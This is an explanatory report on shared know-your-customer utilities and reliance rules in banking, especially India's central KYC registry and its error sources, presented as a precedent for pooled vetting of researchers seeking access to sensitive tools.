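# Shared know-your-customer utilities in banking as a precedent for pooled vetting of researchers

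## What a customer check contains and what banks tried to share

Know your customer (KYC) is the banking industry's term for the checks a financial institution must make on who a customer is and what risk the customer poses. Governments require these checks because criminals need bank accounts. Someone who has sold drugs or taken bribes can launder the money by passing it through ordinary-looking accounts until nobody can trace its origin. Terrorist groups and people under sanctions need accounts too. The legal duty behind KYC is customer due diligence, which requires the institution to identify the customer, verify the identity, understand the purpose of the relationship and monitor it for as long as it lasts.

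The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets the international standard, which it last amended in June 2026. Countries write the standard into their own law. The European Union's latest version is a 2024 regulation that spells out the content of a check in unusual detail. Banks must follow it from July 2027.

A company with accounts at three banks goes through the check three times. Since the 2010s, banks and governments have tried to end that repetition by building shared KYC utilities, which are registries or companies that collect customer records once so that several institutions can use them. The same idea now appeals to people outside banking. Tool providers, meaning companies and institutes that supply AI models, biological design software or synthetic DNA to researchers, have reason to check a scientist's identity, affiliation and purpose before granting access to a sensitive model,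 tool or material. A scientist who needs several tools may go through this researcher vetting several times. Banks faced the same problem earlier and under a heavier legal duty, so their attempts to solve it are a useful precedent.

### The check, step by step

Norrvik Pumps is a fictional Swedish company that makes pumps for fish farms. Siblings Anna and Erik Lind own 30 per cent each, and their retired aunt owns the other 40 per cent through a holding company in Luxembourg, of which she is the sole owner. A hired managing director signs for the firm. Norrvik wants a current account for wages and taxes at one bank (the payroll bank), an account for dollar payments from buyers in Chile and Vietnam at another (the export bank), and a loan for a new factory hall from a third (the lender).

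Each bank starts by collecting identity data. Under the European regulation it must obtain the company's legal form and name, its registered address and main place of business, the country of its creation and the names of its legal representatives. It also collects any registration number, tax number and Legal Entity Identifier, an international reference code for companies. It must find out whether anyone holds shares or a directorship as a nominee, meaning on someone else's behalf. For each individual it needs full names, place and date of birth, nationalities and usual residence. Norrvik gives all three banks the same answers, probably on different forms.

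The bank then checks the answers against independent evidence. *Sound management of risks related to money laundering and financing of terrorism*, guidelines by the Basel Committee of banking supervisors published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), lists the usual evidence. For a company, the bank should obtain the certificate of incorporation and the articles of association. It may also search the corporate register, read the audited accounts, telephone the firm or visit it. For a person, the evidence is a passport or identity card, or in the European Union an electronic identity of sufficiently high assurance. All three banks will pull the same extract from the Swedish company register and look at the same passports.

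Next the bank looks for the beneficial owner, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls a company or account. Anna and Erik are easy to identify. To find the aunt, the bank must look through the Luxembourg holding company and satisfy itself that she isn't acting for someone else. BIS advises that a written declaration from Norrvik is not enough by itself. European Union countries keep central registers of beneficial owners, but a bank must consult the register in addition to the evidence it gathers elsewhere, and must generally report a mismatch between the two within 14 days. European lawmakers thus chose to use a shared record as a cross-check on each bank's own inquiry. The bank must also verify the managing director's identity and authority to sign. That makes four people to check at Norrvik, so its three banks perform twelve identity checks in total.

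The bank also screens Norrvik and its owners against sanctions lists, on which governments and the United Nations name people and organisations whose assets banks must freeze. It checks whether anyone on a list controls the company or owns more than half of it. BIS says a bank may simplify other checks for a low-risk customer but must screen every customer against terrorist lists. Banks also look for politically exposed persons (holders of prominent public office) and their relatives and close associates. Here too, the three banks check the same names against much the same lists, but the results go out of date quickly. The passport Anna showed in March still proves her identity in June, but a sanctions check from March doesn't cover a name the European Union added in May, so banks there must screen again whenever a new designation appears.

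So far the three banks have done nearly the same work, but their work differs when they assess the risk. Each must understand its own relationship with Norrvik, including why the company wants the account, how much money will move, where it comes from and where it goes. The payroll bank expects wages every month and taxes at known dates, and rates the customer as ordinary. The export bank expects large, irregular receipts from two continents. If it classes Norrvik as high risk, it must apply enhanced due diligence, the extra checks for high-risk customers or situations, which can include sign-off by senior management. The lender wants to know what income will repay the loan, so it cares most about Norrvik's finances.

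The last step, monitoring, continues for as long as the bank has the customer. The bank compares what the customer does with what it expected, so a payment of $400,000 from Chile is routine at the export bank but a reason to make enquiries at the payroll bank. The European regulation also requires banks to update the file at least every year for high-risk customers and at least every five years for everyone else, with an earlier review if a customer's circumstances change. The export bank may therefore have to update Norrvik's file every year and the payroll bank only every five years, although the information about the aunt is the same in both files.

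Updating customer files is a burden even inside a single bank. The European Union's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority expects banks to bring existing files up to the 2024 rules, starting with high-risk customers, according to Mondaq's *AMLR ahead*, which covered the authority's first public hearings. In comments filed on 7 May on the authority's draft standards, the European Banking Federation, the banks' trade body, asked it not to make banks re-verify a customer's identity if they had already properly established it (EBF 2026).

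### Facts that travel and judgements that do not

Norrvik's name, registration number, directors and owners are facts that stay the same wherever it banks. Its risk rating and the purpose of an account are judgements about one relationship, and the export bank's judgement would mislead the payroll bank. Most proposals for sharing start from this distinction. BIS guidance on opening accounts separates the data that identify a company from the data that define its risk profile, such as the expected number, size and purpose of transactions. European Union law also makes the distinction. A bank may outsource much of the check to a service provider, while remaining liable for the provider's work, but it may not outsource the decision on a customer's risk profile or the decision to take the customer on.

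There is also a commercial argument for dividing the work at this point. *Saving a bundle on banks' data costs*, by PwC's strategy arm Strategy&, argues that the names of board members and beneficial owners are a commodity, and that no bank gains an edge over its rivals by storing them well. Scott Saunders, director of risk management at the Australian bank Macquarie, argued in Banking Day's *All aboard for KYC utility* that the advantage lies in evaluating the data, which is the part each bank keeps to itself. If both are right, banks can pool the facts without losing a competitive advantage.

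The split isn't clean, however, because how thoroughly a bank should verify a fact depends on the risk, and BIS lists the expected size and use of the account among the deciding factors. The payroll bank could reasonably accept evidence about the Luxembourg holding company that the export bank would find insufficient. "Verified" in a shared record therefore means only that the evidence met the needs of the bank that wrote the record. Standard Chartered's *How to make onboarding new Customers simpler, faster and better* (2019) proposed that banks and regulators agree on one standard beforehand, perhaps beginning with identity alone, where every bank already completes similar steps to similar standards. That works for simple customers, but for Norrvik someone has to decide whether the standard should suit the payroll bank or the export bank, and the other bank would then have too much or too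 little evidence.

A harder problem is that a bank sometimes wants to know another bank's judgement of a customer. BIS considers the case of a new customer who funds an account by transfer from another bank that follows equally strict rules. The transfer offers some reassurance, but the new bank should still do its own due diligence, because the old bank may have asked the customer to leave over worries about illicit activity. A record that holds only names, numbers and documents would look the same whether the customer left in good standing or was pushed out.

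### Three ways to build a shared record

The uploading institution checks the customer and puts the record into the shared system. A relying institution uses a record or check that someone else made. Reliance, in the legal sense, is permission to use another party's customer check in place of one's own, on stated conditions that vary between countries. Re-verification means rechecking a fact that is already marked as checked in the shared record, and a utility saves its members little if they all do it.

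In India, an institution that checks a customer must upload the record to a central registry, from which other institutions can download it. The Ministry of Finance gave the job of running the registry to CERSAI. According to CERSAI's presentation *Central KYC Records Registry*, the registry opened for individuals on 15 July 2016 and for legal entities on 2 April 2021, and held over 400 million records in 2021.

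Swift, the network banks use to send each other payment messages, runs a KYC Registry in which each bank supplies its own data, Swift's staff check them, and the bank decides who may see them. The registry began with correspondent banking, in which one bank holds accounts and makes payments for another, usually across borders. Standard Chartered counted over 3,000 banks in the registry in January 2019. Swift opened it to companies on its network that December, and over 7,700 institutions now use it, according to Swift's *KYC Registry*.

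Six Nordic banks decided to set up a jointly owned company that would collect and verify customer data for all of them. The European Commission had cleared the plan by 5 July 2019, when Swedbank published *The collaboration of six Nordic banks results in a joint KYC company* (2019). Each bank was to invest equally, and the first launch was planned for 2020, serving large and medium-sized Nordic companies. The banks later abandoned the project.

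Under the Indian model, the payroll bank would do the check because it was the first to open an account for Norrvik, and the other two banks would download the record. Under Swift's model, Norrvik would fill in one record itself and grant access three times. The Nordic company would have asked Norrvik for its information once and supplied it to all three banks. These differences determine who has a reason to keep the record accurate and who can be blamed when it is wrong.

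McKinsey's *A KYC–AML utility* describes a range of designs. The least ambitious is a repository of fairly static customer data, the next analyses the members' pooled transactions, and the most ambitious takes over whole investigations. The Indian, Swift and Nordic schemes all belong at the repository end.

### What the banks hoped to gain

The first promise was lower cost. CERSAI told institutions to expect faster account opening, cheaper compliance and less paper to store. In Norrvik's case, eight of the twelve identity checks would disappear if one verification of each person could serve all three banks. The gain would be most visible to customers. Companies would no longer have to fill in a different form for each bank, each asking for what Strategy& described as a variation on the same data. Swift made a similar offer to banks as customers of one another. Swift's *HSBC and J.P. Morgan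 cut through complexity* promotes keeping one standard set of data that a bank's counterparties can collect, so that the bank doesn't have to answer each request separately.

The promised improvement in data is harder to assess. One well-kept record in a standard format should be more reliable than three that drift apart, and CERSAI expected fewer fake accounts and an easier way for regulators to see all the accounts linked to a suspect. McKinsey also predicted much better detection of money laundering, because banks would see a more complete picture of how their customers behave. That requires transaction data, which a repository of names and ownership papers doesn't contain, so the gain should be credited to the more ambitious utilities, not to the three designs above.

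The savings were forecast rather than measured, and the forecasts came from operators, member banks and consultants, all of whom had an interest in seeing utilities built. Standard Chartered, though an advocate, was the most guarded. It saw the clearest gains at the start of account opening, for simple and low-risk customers, and warned that using a utility must cost a bank no more than opening the account without one. Many large banks had by then paid for their own digital systems, and for them the eight checks that Norrvik might be spared were already getting cheap.

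## Who answers for a check made by someone else

The export bank could save work by relying on the payroll bank's check of Norrvik, but it will first want to know what happens if the payroll bank made a mistake. Suppose the Linds' aunt holds her 40 per cent on behalf of a convicted fraudster, and the payroll bank never noticed. The fraudster now has a stake in an account at the export bank, whose only error was to trust the payroll bank's file. The export bank answers for the missed owner under the European Union's 2024 regulation, but a bank in its position in the United States might not. That difference strongly affects whether a shared record saves anyone work.

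### Relying on another bank

Most national laws on reliance follow Recommendation 17 of the FATF standard. A country need not permit reliance, but if it does, a bank may use another institution's work for three parts of customer due diligence: identifying the customer and verifying the identity, identifying the beneficial owner, and understanding the purpose of the relationship. The export bank would still have to monitor Norrvik's payments itself.

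The export bank would first make sure that a supervisor oversees the payroll bank and that the payroll bank follows proper rules on customer checks and record-keeping. If the payroll bank were abroad, the export bank would also have to consider that country's risks. The export bank must then immediately obtain the necessary information, such as the names of Norrvik's owners. The payroll bank can keep the passport copies and other documents, provided the export bank has made sure it can get them on request and without delay. The export bank remains ultimately responsible for the check.

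The European Union regulation is binding and more detailed than this outline. A bank may rely only on another "obliged entity", a business with its own legal duty to check customers, such as a bank or a notary. The two must sign a written agreement on how they will share information and documents. When the export bank asks, the payroll bank has five working days to supply the identity information, the evidence used to verify it, and whatever it learned about the purpose of the relationship. Members of the same banking group can replace the agreement with an internal procedure. A bank may not rely on businesses in countries that the Union has identified as high risk, except its own group's branches and subsidiaries there. As in the FATF standard, the relying bank keeps ultimate responsibility.

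The permission doesn't cover the sanctions check, the search for politically exposed persons or the check on whoever signs for the customer, which the regulation lists as separate duties. On a literal reading, the export bank and the lender could rely on the payroll bank's checks on Anna, Erik and the aunt, but each would have to verify the managing director itself. Reliance would then spare the three banks six of their twelve identity checks, compared with eight under a perfect shared record.

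European banks also do not yet know how supervisors will apply these articles. The Anti-Money Laundering Authority must issue guidelines on reliance by 10 July 2027, the day the regulation takes effect. On 2 December 2026 it published guidelines on risk assessment and on monitoring (Abbott Pugh, 2026, *AMLA wants firms to notice when ownership changes*), but none on reliance. A bank that drafts a reliance agreement now must partly guess what its supervisor will accept.

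### The American excuse

eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, the current rule, requires American banks to run a written customer identification programme. A bank must collect each customer's name, address, identification number and, for a person, date of birth. It must also verify the customer's identity within a reasonable time, keep records, and compare the customer with any terrorist lists the government designates. A bank may rely on another financial institution for any of these steps if the customer has or is opening an account there too, and if the reliance is reasonable under the circumstances. The other institution must be legally required to run an anti-money-laundering programme and must answer to a federal financial regulator. It must also sign a contract requiring it to certify every year that it has put its programme into practice and will carry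 out the agreed steps.

These conditions limit how many banks can rely on one another's checks. A Swedish bank with no American presence has no federal regulator, so a New York bank couldn't use the payroll bank's work on Norrvik under this rule. The paperwork also grows quickly with the number of banks. Twenty American banks that all relied on one another through separate contracts would need 190 contracts, plus 380 certificates every year.

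In return, the relying bank can avoid responsibility for the other institution's failure, which neither FATF nor the European Union allows. The U.S. Treasury and the bank regulators wrote in the preamble to the 2003 rule that a bank "will not be held responsible" if it can show that its reliance was reasonable and that it obtained the contracts and certificates. If any condition is missing, the bank remains solely responsible. Banks had told the regulators that a customer with a credit card, a mortgage and a brokerage account at three sister companies might go through much the same check three times, and that each company had to keep its own copy of the records.

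It is unclear how far a bank can rely on this excuse, because it appears only in the preamble, where the regulators explain the rule. The rule itself contains only the conditions. Neither text defines "reasonable", but a bank that kept relying on a partner after finding errors in several of the partner's files would presumably struggle to show that its reliance was reasonable.

The latest American proposal concerns repeated checks by the same bank. In November 2026 the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network proposed to write into its rules an existing relief that lets a bank skip identifying and verifying a company's beneficial owners again each time the company opens another account, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence, Codify Beneficial Ownership Relief* (2026). That would help Norrvik if it opened a second account at the same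 bank, but none of the three changes that Newsroom America lists concerns reliance between banks.

### Contractors and databases

People easily confuse reliance with outsourcing, in which a bank hires someone to do the bank's own check. FATF's notes to Recommendation 17 distinguish the two by whose procedures apply. An institution on which a bank relies usually has its own relationship with the customer and follows its own procedures, while a contractor follows the bank's procedures under the bank's control.

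Under the European Union's rule on outsourcing, the contractor's mistakes count as the bank's. The bank must also notify its supervisor before the work starts, inspect the contractor regularly, and be able to show that it understands how the contractor works and why. American rules assign blame the same way. The 2003 preamble gives the example of a car dealer or mortgage broker who verifies a borrower's identity as the bank's agent. The bank is responsible for the agent's mistakes, though it might not have been responsible for those of another bank.

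A bank can also use a registry just as a source of information. The American rule lists several ways to verify a customer without documents, including comparing the customer's information with a credit agency's records or a public database and asking other financial institutions for references. The bank is then making its own check, using the database as evidence. Because no one else has taken on any part of its duty, the bank bears all the blame if the check is wrong.

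A shared KYC utility could fall under any of these headings, and the heading matters more than the technology. European banks may rely only on other obliged entities, so a utility that has no customer-checking duty of its own would have to be a contractor or a source of information. The planned Nordic company fits the contractor's role best. Each of its six owner banks would have had to ensure that the company applied that bank's own policies, so the banks would have needed either one common policy or a company able to apply six. Swift's registry is closer to a source of information, because the data come from the bank being checked. India's registry holds records made by regulated institutions, and the country has its own reliance rule, which changed in 2025.

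American regulators have enforced the rule on contractors against Metropolitan Commercial Bank of New York, which issued prepaid cards through an outside company that managed the card programme. In 2020 criminals opened card accounts and moved hundreds of millions of dollars in stolen unemployment benefits through them. In October 2023 the Federal Reserve fined the bank about $14.5 million for breaking the customer identification rules and managing the outside company poorly, and New York's financial regulator fined it a further $15 million. The bank could not pass the blame to the outside company. A bank's lawyers can cite these fines when someone proposes to skip a check, but the case involved a contractor, so it did not test the rule that excuses a bank for relying on another bank.

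### When it pays to check again

A bank with access to a shared record can leave the record alone or re-verify it. The choice comes down to three quantities. Let q be the chance that the record is wrong, L the loss that falls on this bank if it is wrong, and c the cost of the bank's own check. Leaving the record alone costs the bank q × L on average, and checking again costs c. The bank re-verifies when

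q × L > c

which is the same as saying that q is greater than c divided by L.

Indian prices give an idea of c. Puranik (2023), in *C-KYC gets thumbs down from banks*, reports that a check through the central registry cost 1.10 rupees, against 15 to 30 rupees for verification by video or in person. Gupta (2026), in *Central KYC 2.0*, gives similar figures for the registry's launch in 2016: around 1 rupee to upload, download or update a record, and 20 to 35 rupees for a fresh check on paper. Both sets are press figures, not the registry's own tariff, but they agree well enough for a rough estimate.

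Suppose L is 100,000 rupees, a round number chosen for illustration that might cover a modest loan a fraudster never repays plus the cost of explaining the matter to a supervisor. At 15 rupees a check, re-verification saves the bank money once q exceeds 0.015 per cent, or about one wrong record in 6,700. At 30 rupees, the threshold is 0.03 per cent, or about one in 3,300.

A bank with 10,000 new customers on file in the registry would pay 11,000 rupees to download their records. Checking all of them again would add 150,000 to 300,000 rupees, as much as two or three bad records would cost. The download price doesn't affect the decision to recheck, because the bank has paid it either way. A bank that intends to check everyone again gains little from the registry beyond saved typing, and pays an extra 1.10 rupees per customer.

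The threshold moves a great deal with L:

| Loss per wrong record (L), in rupees | Threshold for q if a check costs 15 rupees | Threshold for q if a check costs 30 rupees |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.5% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 0.15% | 0.3% |
| 100,000 | 0.015% | 0.03% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0015% | 0.003% |

It is easy to overstate the expected loss by accident, by counting every error in q but only the costly ones in L. A misspelt street name makes a record wrong but costs the bank nothing. If only one wrong record in a hundred leads to a loss of 100,000 rupees, the average loss per wrong record is 1,000 rupees, and the bank should tolerate errors in 1.5 to 3 per cent of records. Complaints about a registry's quality therefore don't show whether a bank should tolerate its errors unless they identify which kinds are common. Puranik mentions unreadable data and blurry images, which make a record hard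 to use but don't mean that the customer is an impostor.

Checking a company costs much more than checking an ordinary account holder. Suppose the export bank would spend 500 euros of staff time untangling Norrvik's ownership, and would lose 50,000 euros on average if the file named the wrong owners. (Both numbers are invented.) Re-verification then saves money only if q, the chance that the file is wrong, exceeds 1 per cent. The export bank can therefore rely on a payroll bank that gets the owners right 99 times in 100, whereas the Indian bank, at the higher price of a check, needs a registry that is right 9,997 times in 10,000. On these numbers, a shared record is more likely to work for complicated companies than for ordinary account holders, even though an ordinary account holder's record is much easier to standardise.

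The rules on responsibility affect L, the loss a bank bears when a check turns out to be wrong. A European bank that relies on another bank's check bears all of L. An American bank that has met the conditions for relying on another avoids the regulator's penalty but still bears the loss on an unpaid loan. If this protection removed nine-tenths of L, the threshold for repeating a check would rise tenfold, and the American bank would skip many checks that a European bank would repeat. The effect is limited because the protection applies only if the reliance was reasonable, and a bank that knows the records are poor can't easily claim that it was.

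### The bank that wrote the record

The relying bank has to take q as given, but the uploading bank has a good deal of control over it. The uploading bank can scan the passport properly, fill in every field, and correct the record when the customer moves house. It has a reason to check its own customer well, because it bears its own losses on that customer. It has much less reason to make the uploaded copy good enough for other banks, since its own staff can look in the original file.

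Suppose five banks use a record that has a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong, and each would lose 100,000 rupees if it were. The expected loss is 100 rupees per bank, so all five re-verify the record, at 15 to 30 rupees each. If the uploading bank spent 10 rupees more on the record and cut the chance of error to 0.01 per cent, the expected loss would fall to 10 rupees per bank, less than the price of any check, and all five could stop re-verifying. Each would be better off by 5 to 20 rupees, or 25 to 100 rupees in total. But the uploading bank would pay the 10 rupees and receive none of the gain, so it doesn't spend them, and the five banks keep re-verifying.

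Making the uploading bank bear the loss would give it a reason to check carefully, but the payroll bank may earn very little from Norrvik's wage account. If it had to compensate every bank that later used its file, it would be insuring the export bank's large foreign receipts and the lender's factory loan for no premium. Without a fee or a cap on its liability, it would have good reason to upload as little as the law permits. The relying banks would also have less reason to look carefully at what they downloaded. Reliance agreements could divide the loss between the two sides, or pay the uploading bank for good records, but under European law the export bank would still answer to its supervisor whatever the contract provides.

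### What the sum leaves out

The formula assumes that a bank's own check catches every error, but some will slip through. If the check catches a share d of errors, the bank should re-verify only when d × q × L > c. If it catches half of them, the Indian thresholds double to between 0.03 and 0.06 per cent.

The value of d depends mostly on whether the second check differs from the first. A forged passport that fooled the payroll bank may well fool the export bank too. In the 2003 preamble, American regulators told banks they need not establish whether a government had validly issued a passport or driving licence, although they must take account of obvious signs of fraud. They also encouraged banks to ask for more than one document and to use other methods, because customers may hold forged or illegally obtained papers. Looking at the same scan again adds little, whereas comparing the customer's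 details with an independent database may cost the same and catch far more.

Supervisors can also force a bank to check again. Under the European Union regulation, a bank must carry out due diligence when it doubts the truth or adequacy of identification data it already has, and must be able to show its supervisor at any time that its measures fit the risk. India's central bank went further in 2023, when, as Puranik reported, it classed customers who had joined through the registry as high risk, which meant an additional check in person or by video. Let F be what a bank expects to lose by skipping a check that its supervisor wants, whether or not the record is right. The condition becomes d × q × L + F > c. If F alone is greater than c, the bank will check again even when it knows the registry's record is perfect.

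A reported price of 15 to 30 rupees presumably also understates the cost c, because it leaves out the business lost when the bank asks for a video call and applicants abandon the process. If one applicant in a hundred gives up, and a new customer is worth 1,000 rupees to the bank, that loss adds 10 rupees to every check and raises the threshold by a third to two-thirds.

Selling more products can give a bank reasons both to rely on a shared identity record and to repeat the check. Gupta argues that a shared record makes it cheaper to sell insurance, funds and pensions to people who already have a bank account, because once the customer consents nobody has to verify them again. But banks also want to know things that a basic identity record may lack, such as a customer's income, plans and current telephone number, and they have to talk to the customer to find out. Asking to see a passport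 during that conversation costs very little extra. If the extra cost is 3 rupees, the bank in the Indian example should re-verify if at least one record in 33,000 is wrong.

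## How records enter India's central registry and how they go wrong

A registry's error rate could be one record in 33,000 or one in 33, depending on how records enter it and what happens to them afterwards. India's central bank and the operator of the country's Central KYC Records Registry have both published detailed rules, which show how a record gets from the bank counter into the database and where mistakes can occur.

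### One customer's record

According to CERSAI, the idea dates from February 2012, when the Department of Financial Services in India's Ministry of Finance formed a group to plan a registry. The government appointed CERSAI to run it in November 2015. CERSAI's full name is the Central Registry of Securitisation Asset Reconstruction and Security Interest of India, because its other job is to record lenders' claims over borrowers' property. Rules under the Prevention of Money-Laundering Act create the duty to use the KYC registry, and the Reserve Bank of India (2025), the country's central bank, sets out what commercial banks must do.

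Meera Nair, a fictional schoolteacher in Kochi, opens a savings account in January 2026. Her bank searches the registry, finds no record of her, and so checks her identity itself. She gives it her tax number and proof of her Aadhaar number, the identity number that India issues to its residents. If the bank can't confirm the Aadhaar details electronically, an officer photographs Meera and her original document on the spot and checks that the faces match. The bank then fills in a standard template and uploads the record, which it must do within 10 days of taking her on. The registry's software compares her personal details and documents with the records it already holds. If it finds no match, it generates a 14-digit identifier, which the bank must pass on to Meera.

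In June Meera asks another lender for a car loan. The lender must ask for her identifier or search for it, then download her record with her explicit consent. She consents by reading out a one-time code that the registry sends to the mobile number in her record, a step that began in May 2025, according to *CERSAI / CKYC Circulars*, an unofficial, AI-generated index of the operator's notices. The lender must not ask for the same papers again unless the record is incomplete or out of date, or the lender thinks a further check is necessary. Under a rule that changed in 2025, it may also accept a current record as proof of her identity.

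In September Meera moves to Pune. She has 30 days to give her bank any updated document, and the bank has seven days to send the change to the registry. The registry then notifies every institution that has dealt with her, and each bank among them must download the new version and correct its own file. If everyone meets the deadlines, the notification goes out within 37 days of the change, and Meera has to tell only one institution.

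### How often anyone reads a record

ThePrint reported that the registry took nearly two years to reach 100 million uploads, in March 2019, and another 17 months to pass 250 million. Gupta, citing CERSAI's own filings, reports that it held about 1.03 billion individual registrations at the end of 2025, and also gives industry estimates near 1.2 billion. These are counts of registrations, and some people have more than one.

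Size shows that institutions obey the duty to upload. The number of downloads is a better measure of whether anyone uses what the others put in. CERSAI published quarterly counts of both up to March 2021, which add up as follows:

| Year to March | Uploads (millions) | Downloads (millions) | Downloads per 100 uploads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 (from July 2016) | 1.3 | 0.2 | 15 |
| 2018 | 23.5 | 2.8 | 12 |
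| 2019 | 76.5 | 11.1 | 15 |
| 2020 | 112.3 | 48.4 | 43 |
| 2021 | 144.0 | 65.1 | 45 |

Over the whole period, institutions uploaded about 358 million records and downloaded about 128 million, or 36 downloads for every 100 uploads. In the last quarter, there were 52 downloads for every 100 uploads.

The early shortfall in downloads is partly because one institution must upload a person's record before another can download it, so a young registry will always have more uploads than downloads. If every customer eventually dealt with three institutions, and the second and third both downloaded the record, there would be 200 downloads for every 100 uploads. By that standard, the registry was still some way from working as intended in early 2021, though it was improving.

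Even the download count overstates the saving, because it includes institutions fetching a corrected address for an existing customer and banks that download a record but then check the customer from scratch anyway. Downloads jumped from 4.5 million to 20.3 million in the third quarter of 2019 and then fell back to 11.5 million, which looks more like a few large institutions fetching records in bulk than a rush of new customers. The counts also end when the registry held about two-fifths as many records as it does now, so they can't show how banks responded to later rule changes.

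### What software can test

The registry's software checks every upload and returns an error message for any it rejects. The Central KYC Records Registry (2025) restated the tests in a notice to all its members on 20 November 2025. Institutions must scan documents at 150 to 200 dots per inch. The customer's photograph must be in colour, measure 200 by 230 pixels and be no larger than 100 kilobytes. An individual's record may not exceed 350 kilobytes, and a company's 5 megabytes. The mandatory fields must be filled in, the tax number must be in the right format, and postcodes, districts, states and countries must match standard lists. The software also checks for junk in the fields for parents' and spouses' names, mobile numbers and email addresses.

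These tests are easy to run and stop many bad files, but a file can pass all of them and still be hard to read. At 150 dots per inch, a letter one millimetre tall is about six pixels high, barely enough to tell a 3 from an 8. The cap on file size makes this worse. If the photograph uses its full 100 kilobytes, 250 remain for all the documents in the record. A full A4 page scanned at 150 dots per inch has about 2.2 million pixels, so one page gets less than one bit per pixel and two pages get less than half a bit per pixel, compared with 24 in an uncompressed colour scan. Black text on white paper should survive that much compression, but a photocopy of a patterned identity document may not. Some of the blurred images that banks complain about could therefore come from careful staff compressing a decent scan to fit the limit.

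Format checks cannot establish whether a document is genuine or belongs to the person who presented it. Suppose a fraudster had gone to a bank before Meera did, with a forged document that carried her name and his photograph, and the officer had been fooled. With a sharp scan and every field filled in, the software would issue an identifier. When Meera applied for her car loan, the lender would find a stranger's face next to her name. The junk filter has the same limitation. It can presumably reject a mobile number made up of ten zeros, but it cannot detect that a plausible number belongs to Meera's cousin.

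CERSAI's notice leaves all of this to the uploading institution, which is responsible under the anti-money-laundering rules for the completeness, correctness, authenticity and legibility of what it sends. The registry therefore stores the result of the first bank's identity check and adds no check of its own.

The central bank does require a warning on one kind of weak record. A customer can open an account remotely by entering a code sent to the phone linked to her Aadhaar number. The bank must cap the combined balance of such accounts at 100,000 rupees and carry out a fuller check within a year. When it uploads the record, it must state how it opened the account, and other institutions must not use that record to open accounts.

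### Who complains, and about what

Bhatnagar (2025), in *Significant challenges remain in building a secure CKYC*, describes records with mismatched names, blurred photographs and documents filed under the wrong label. Harsh Roongta, who founded an investment advisory firm, told her that banks upload records so incomplete or inconsistent that nobody can decipher the documents. He blamed the registry for accepting them and said that, by contrast, the KYC registration agencies serving India's securities market verify data thoroughly.

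Roongta's clients are investors, so he uses the securities agencies but sees the central registry from outside. The bankers who complained to Puranik in 2023 about unreadable data were better placed to judge the registry because they downloaded its records. The operator's conduct also supports their complaint. According to *CERSAI / CKYC Circulars*, it sent members the same limits on scans and photographs in June 2023, to reduce rejections and improve the images. It repeated them in November 2025, which suggests the problem had persisted. Alok Rastogi of RBL Bank was more hopeful, telling Bhatnagar that rules in force since November 2024 could reduce inaccuracies because they make banks more responsible for what they post.

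The securities agencies show that records can be checked on a large scale before they are accepted. One of these agencies, CDSL Ventures, reached 100 million records in January 2026, according to Angel One's *CDSL Ventures Crosses 10 Crore KYC Records Milestone* (2026). That is about a tenth of the central registry's total.

Suppose clerks did the same at the central registry, spending one minute looking at each of the 144 million records that institutions uploaded in the year to March 2021. That would take 2.4 million hours, or a year's work for about 1,260 people. If each clerk cost 400,000 rupees a year (an invented figure), the check would add about 3.50 rupees to the cost of each record. The registry charges around 1 rupee for an upload, so it couldn't absorb that. Raising the fee to 4.50 rupees might annoy the banks that pay it, but the fee would still be far less than the 20 to 35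 rupees that, according to Gupta, institutions typically paid for a fresh check on paper. The clerks would catch illegible scans and names that don't match the document, but very few forgeries.

Stricter checks also put people off. Shefali Satsangee, who distributes mutual funds in Agra, told Bhatnagar that first-time investors must complete a validation step even after registering. The one-time code expires quickly, so the distributor has to start again if the investor isn't available then.

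It is harder to establish how often the records are wrong. CERSAI's notice of November 2025 gives neither a rejection rate nor an error rate, and Roongta offered no count. Complaints alone can't supply q, the chance that a record is wrong. A rejection rate wouldn't either, because it counts the files the software rejected, and the harmful records are among those it accepted.

An audit could measure the share of wrong records at little cost. The auditor would pick accepted records at random and check each customer again, and should count illegible scans, old addresses and mistaken identities separately. At 30 rupees each, 10,000 checks would cost 300,000 rupees. If all 10,000 records were right, a bank could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.03 per cent of all records were wrong. Below that rate, a 30-rupee check is not worth making to avoid a loss of 100,000 rupees.

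### Errors that arrive later

A record that was correct on the first day can go wrong in the registry. The most common cause may be duplication. HyperVerge's *CKYCRR*, a page by a company that sells identity checks, describes how an institution searches on a single field, finds nothing, collects the customer's papers again and creates a second record. For example, Meera's car lender might search on her new mobile number when the registry has only the old one. The software should still detect the match when the lender uploads her record, but it may miss it if the lender has spelt her name differently and scanned her driving licence instead of her Aadhaar document.

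Banks can't always match records by Aadhaar number, the obvious identifier, because the Reserve Bank of India doesn't make Aadhaar compulsory for KYC. When a bank doesn't need to authenticate the number, it must also make sure the customer blacks it out. According to *CERSAI / CKYC Circulars*, the operator told institutions in April 2026 that before uploading a new record they should search on several fields, including the phone number, the tax number, and the last four Aadhaar digits combined with name, birth date and gender.

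Infinity Compliance's *CKYC Registry 2.0 to go live with DigiLocker integration by Feb-end*, a reposted press report, calls duplicate records a long-standing problem. The second version of the registry should be able to merge them and check documents with the authorities that issued them, but on 2 December 2026 the finance ministry was still waiting to launch it, according to Business Standard's *Govt eyes immediate launch of CKYCRR 2.0* (2026).

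Besides cluttering the database, duplicates can stop updates from reaching all of a customer's institutions, because the registry notifies only those linked to the updated record. If Meera has two records and her savings bank reports the move to Pune on the first, the car lender, linked only to the second, will not be notified.

Institutions can also damage a record by updating it. In *CKYC circular on Modification of Customer Information (Mobile Number)*, CERSAI warned members against changing a customer's mobile number without her consent, which it called a grave breach of data integrity and privacy. The registry uses that number to ask for consent, so if a bank replaces Meera's number with someone else's, the consent codes for her record go to the wrong phone. CERSAI had already told institutions in July 2025 to compare their data with the registry's. *CERSAI / CKYC Circulars* reports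 that, in the same month, CERSAI blamed technical faults at outside vendors for unauthorised downloads and repeated updates, and reminded institutions that they hire such vendors at their own risk.

The procedure that spreads corrections also spreads these mistakes. Once the registry notifies a bank of a change, the bank must fetch the new version and amend its own file. A typing error that would have stayed at one bank before the registry existed can now overwrite a correct entry at every bank that has dealt with the customer, unless somebody compares the two versions first.

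The deadlines for address changes add to the risk. A customer can declare a new address by email or at a cash machine, and the bank then has two months to confirm it, for instance by sending a letter. But the bank must pass updated information to the registry within seven days. Read literally, these rules let an unconfirmed address stay in the registry for about seven weeks and require other banks to copy it into their files.

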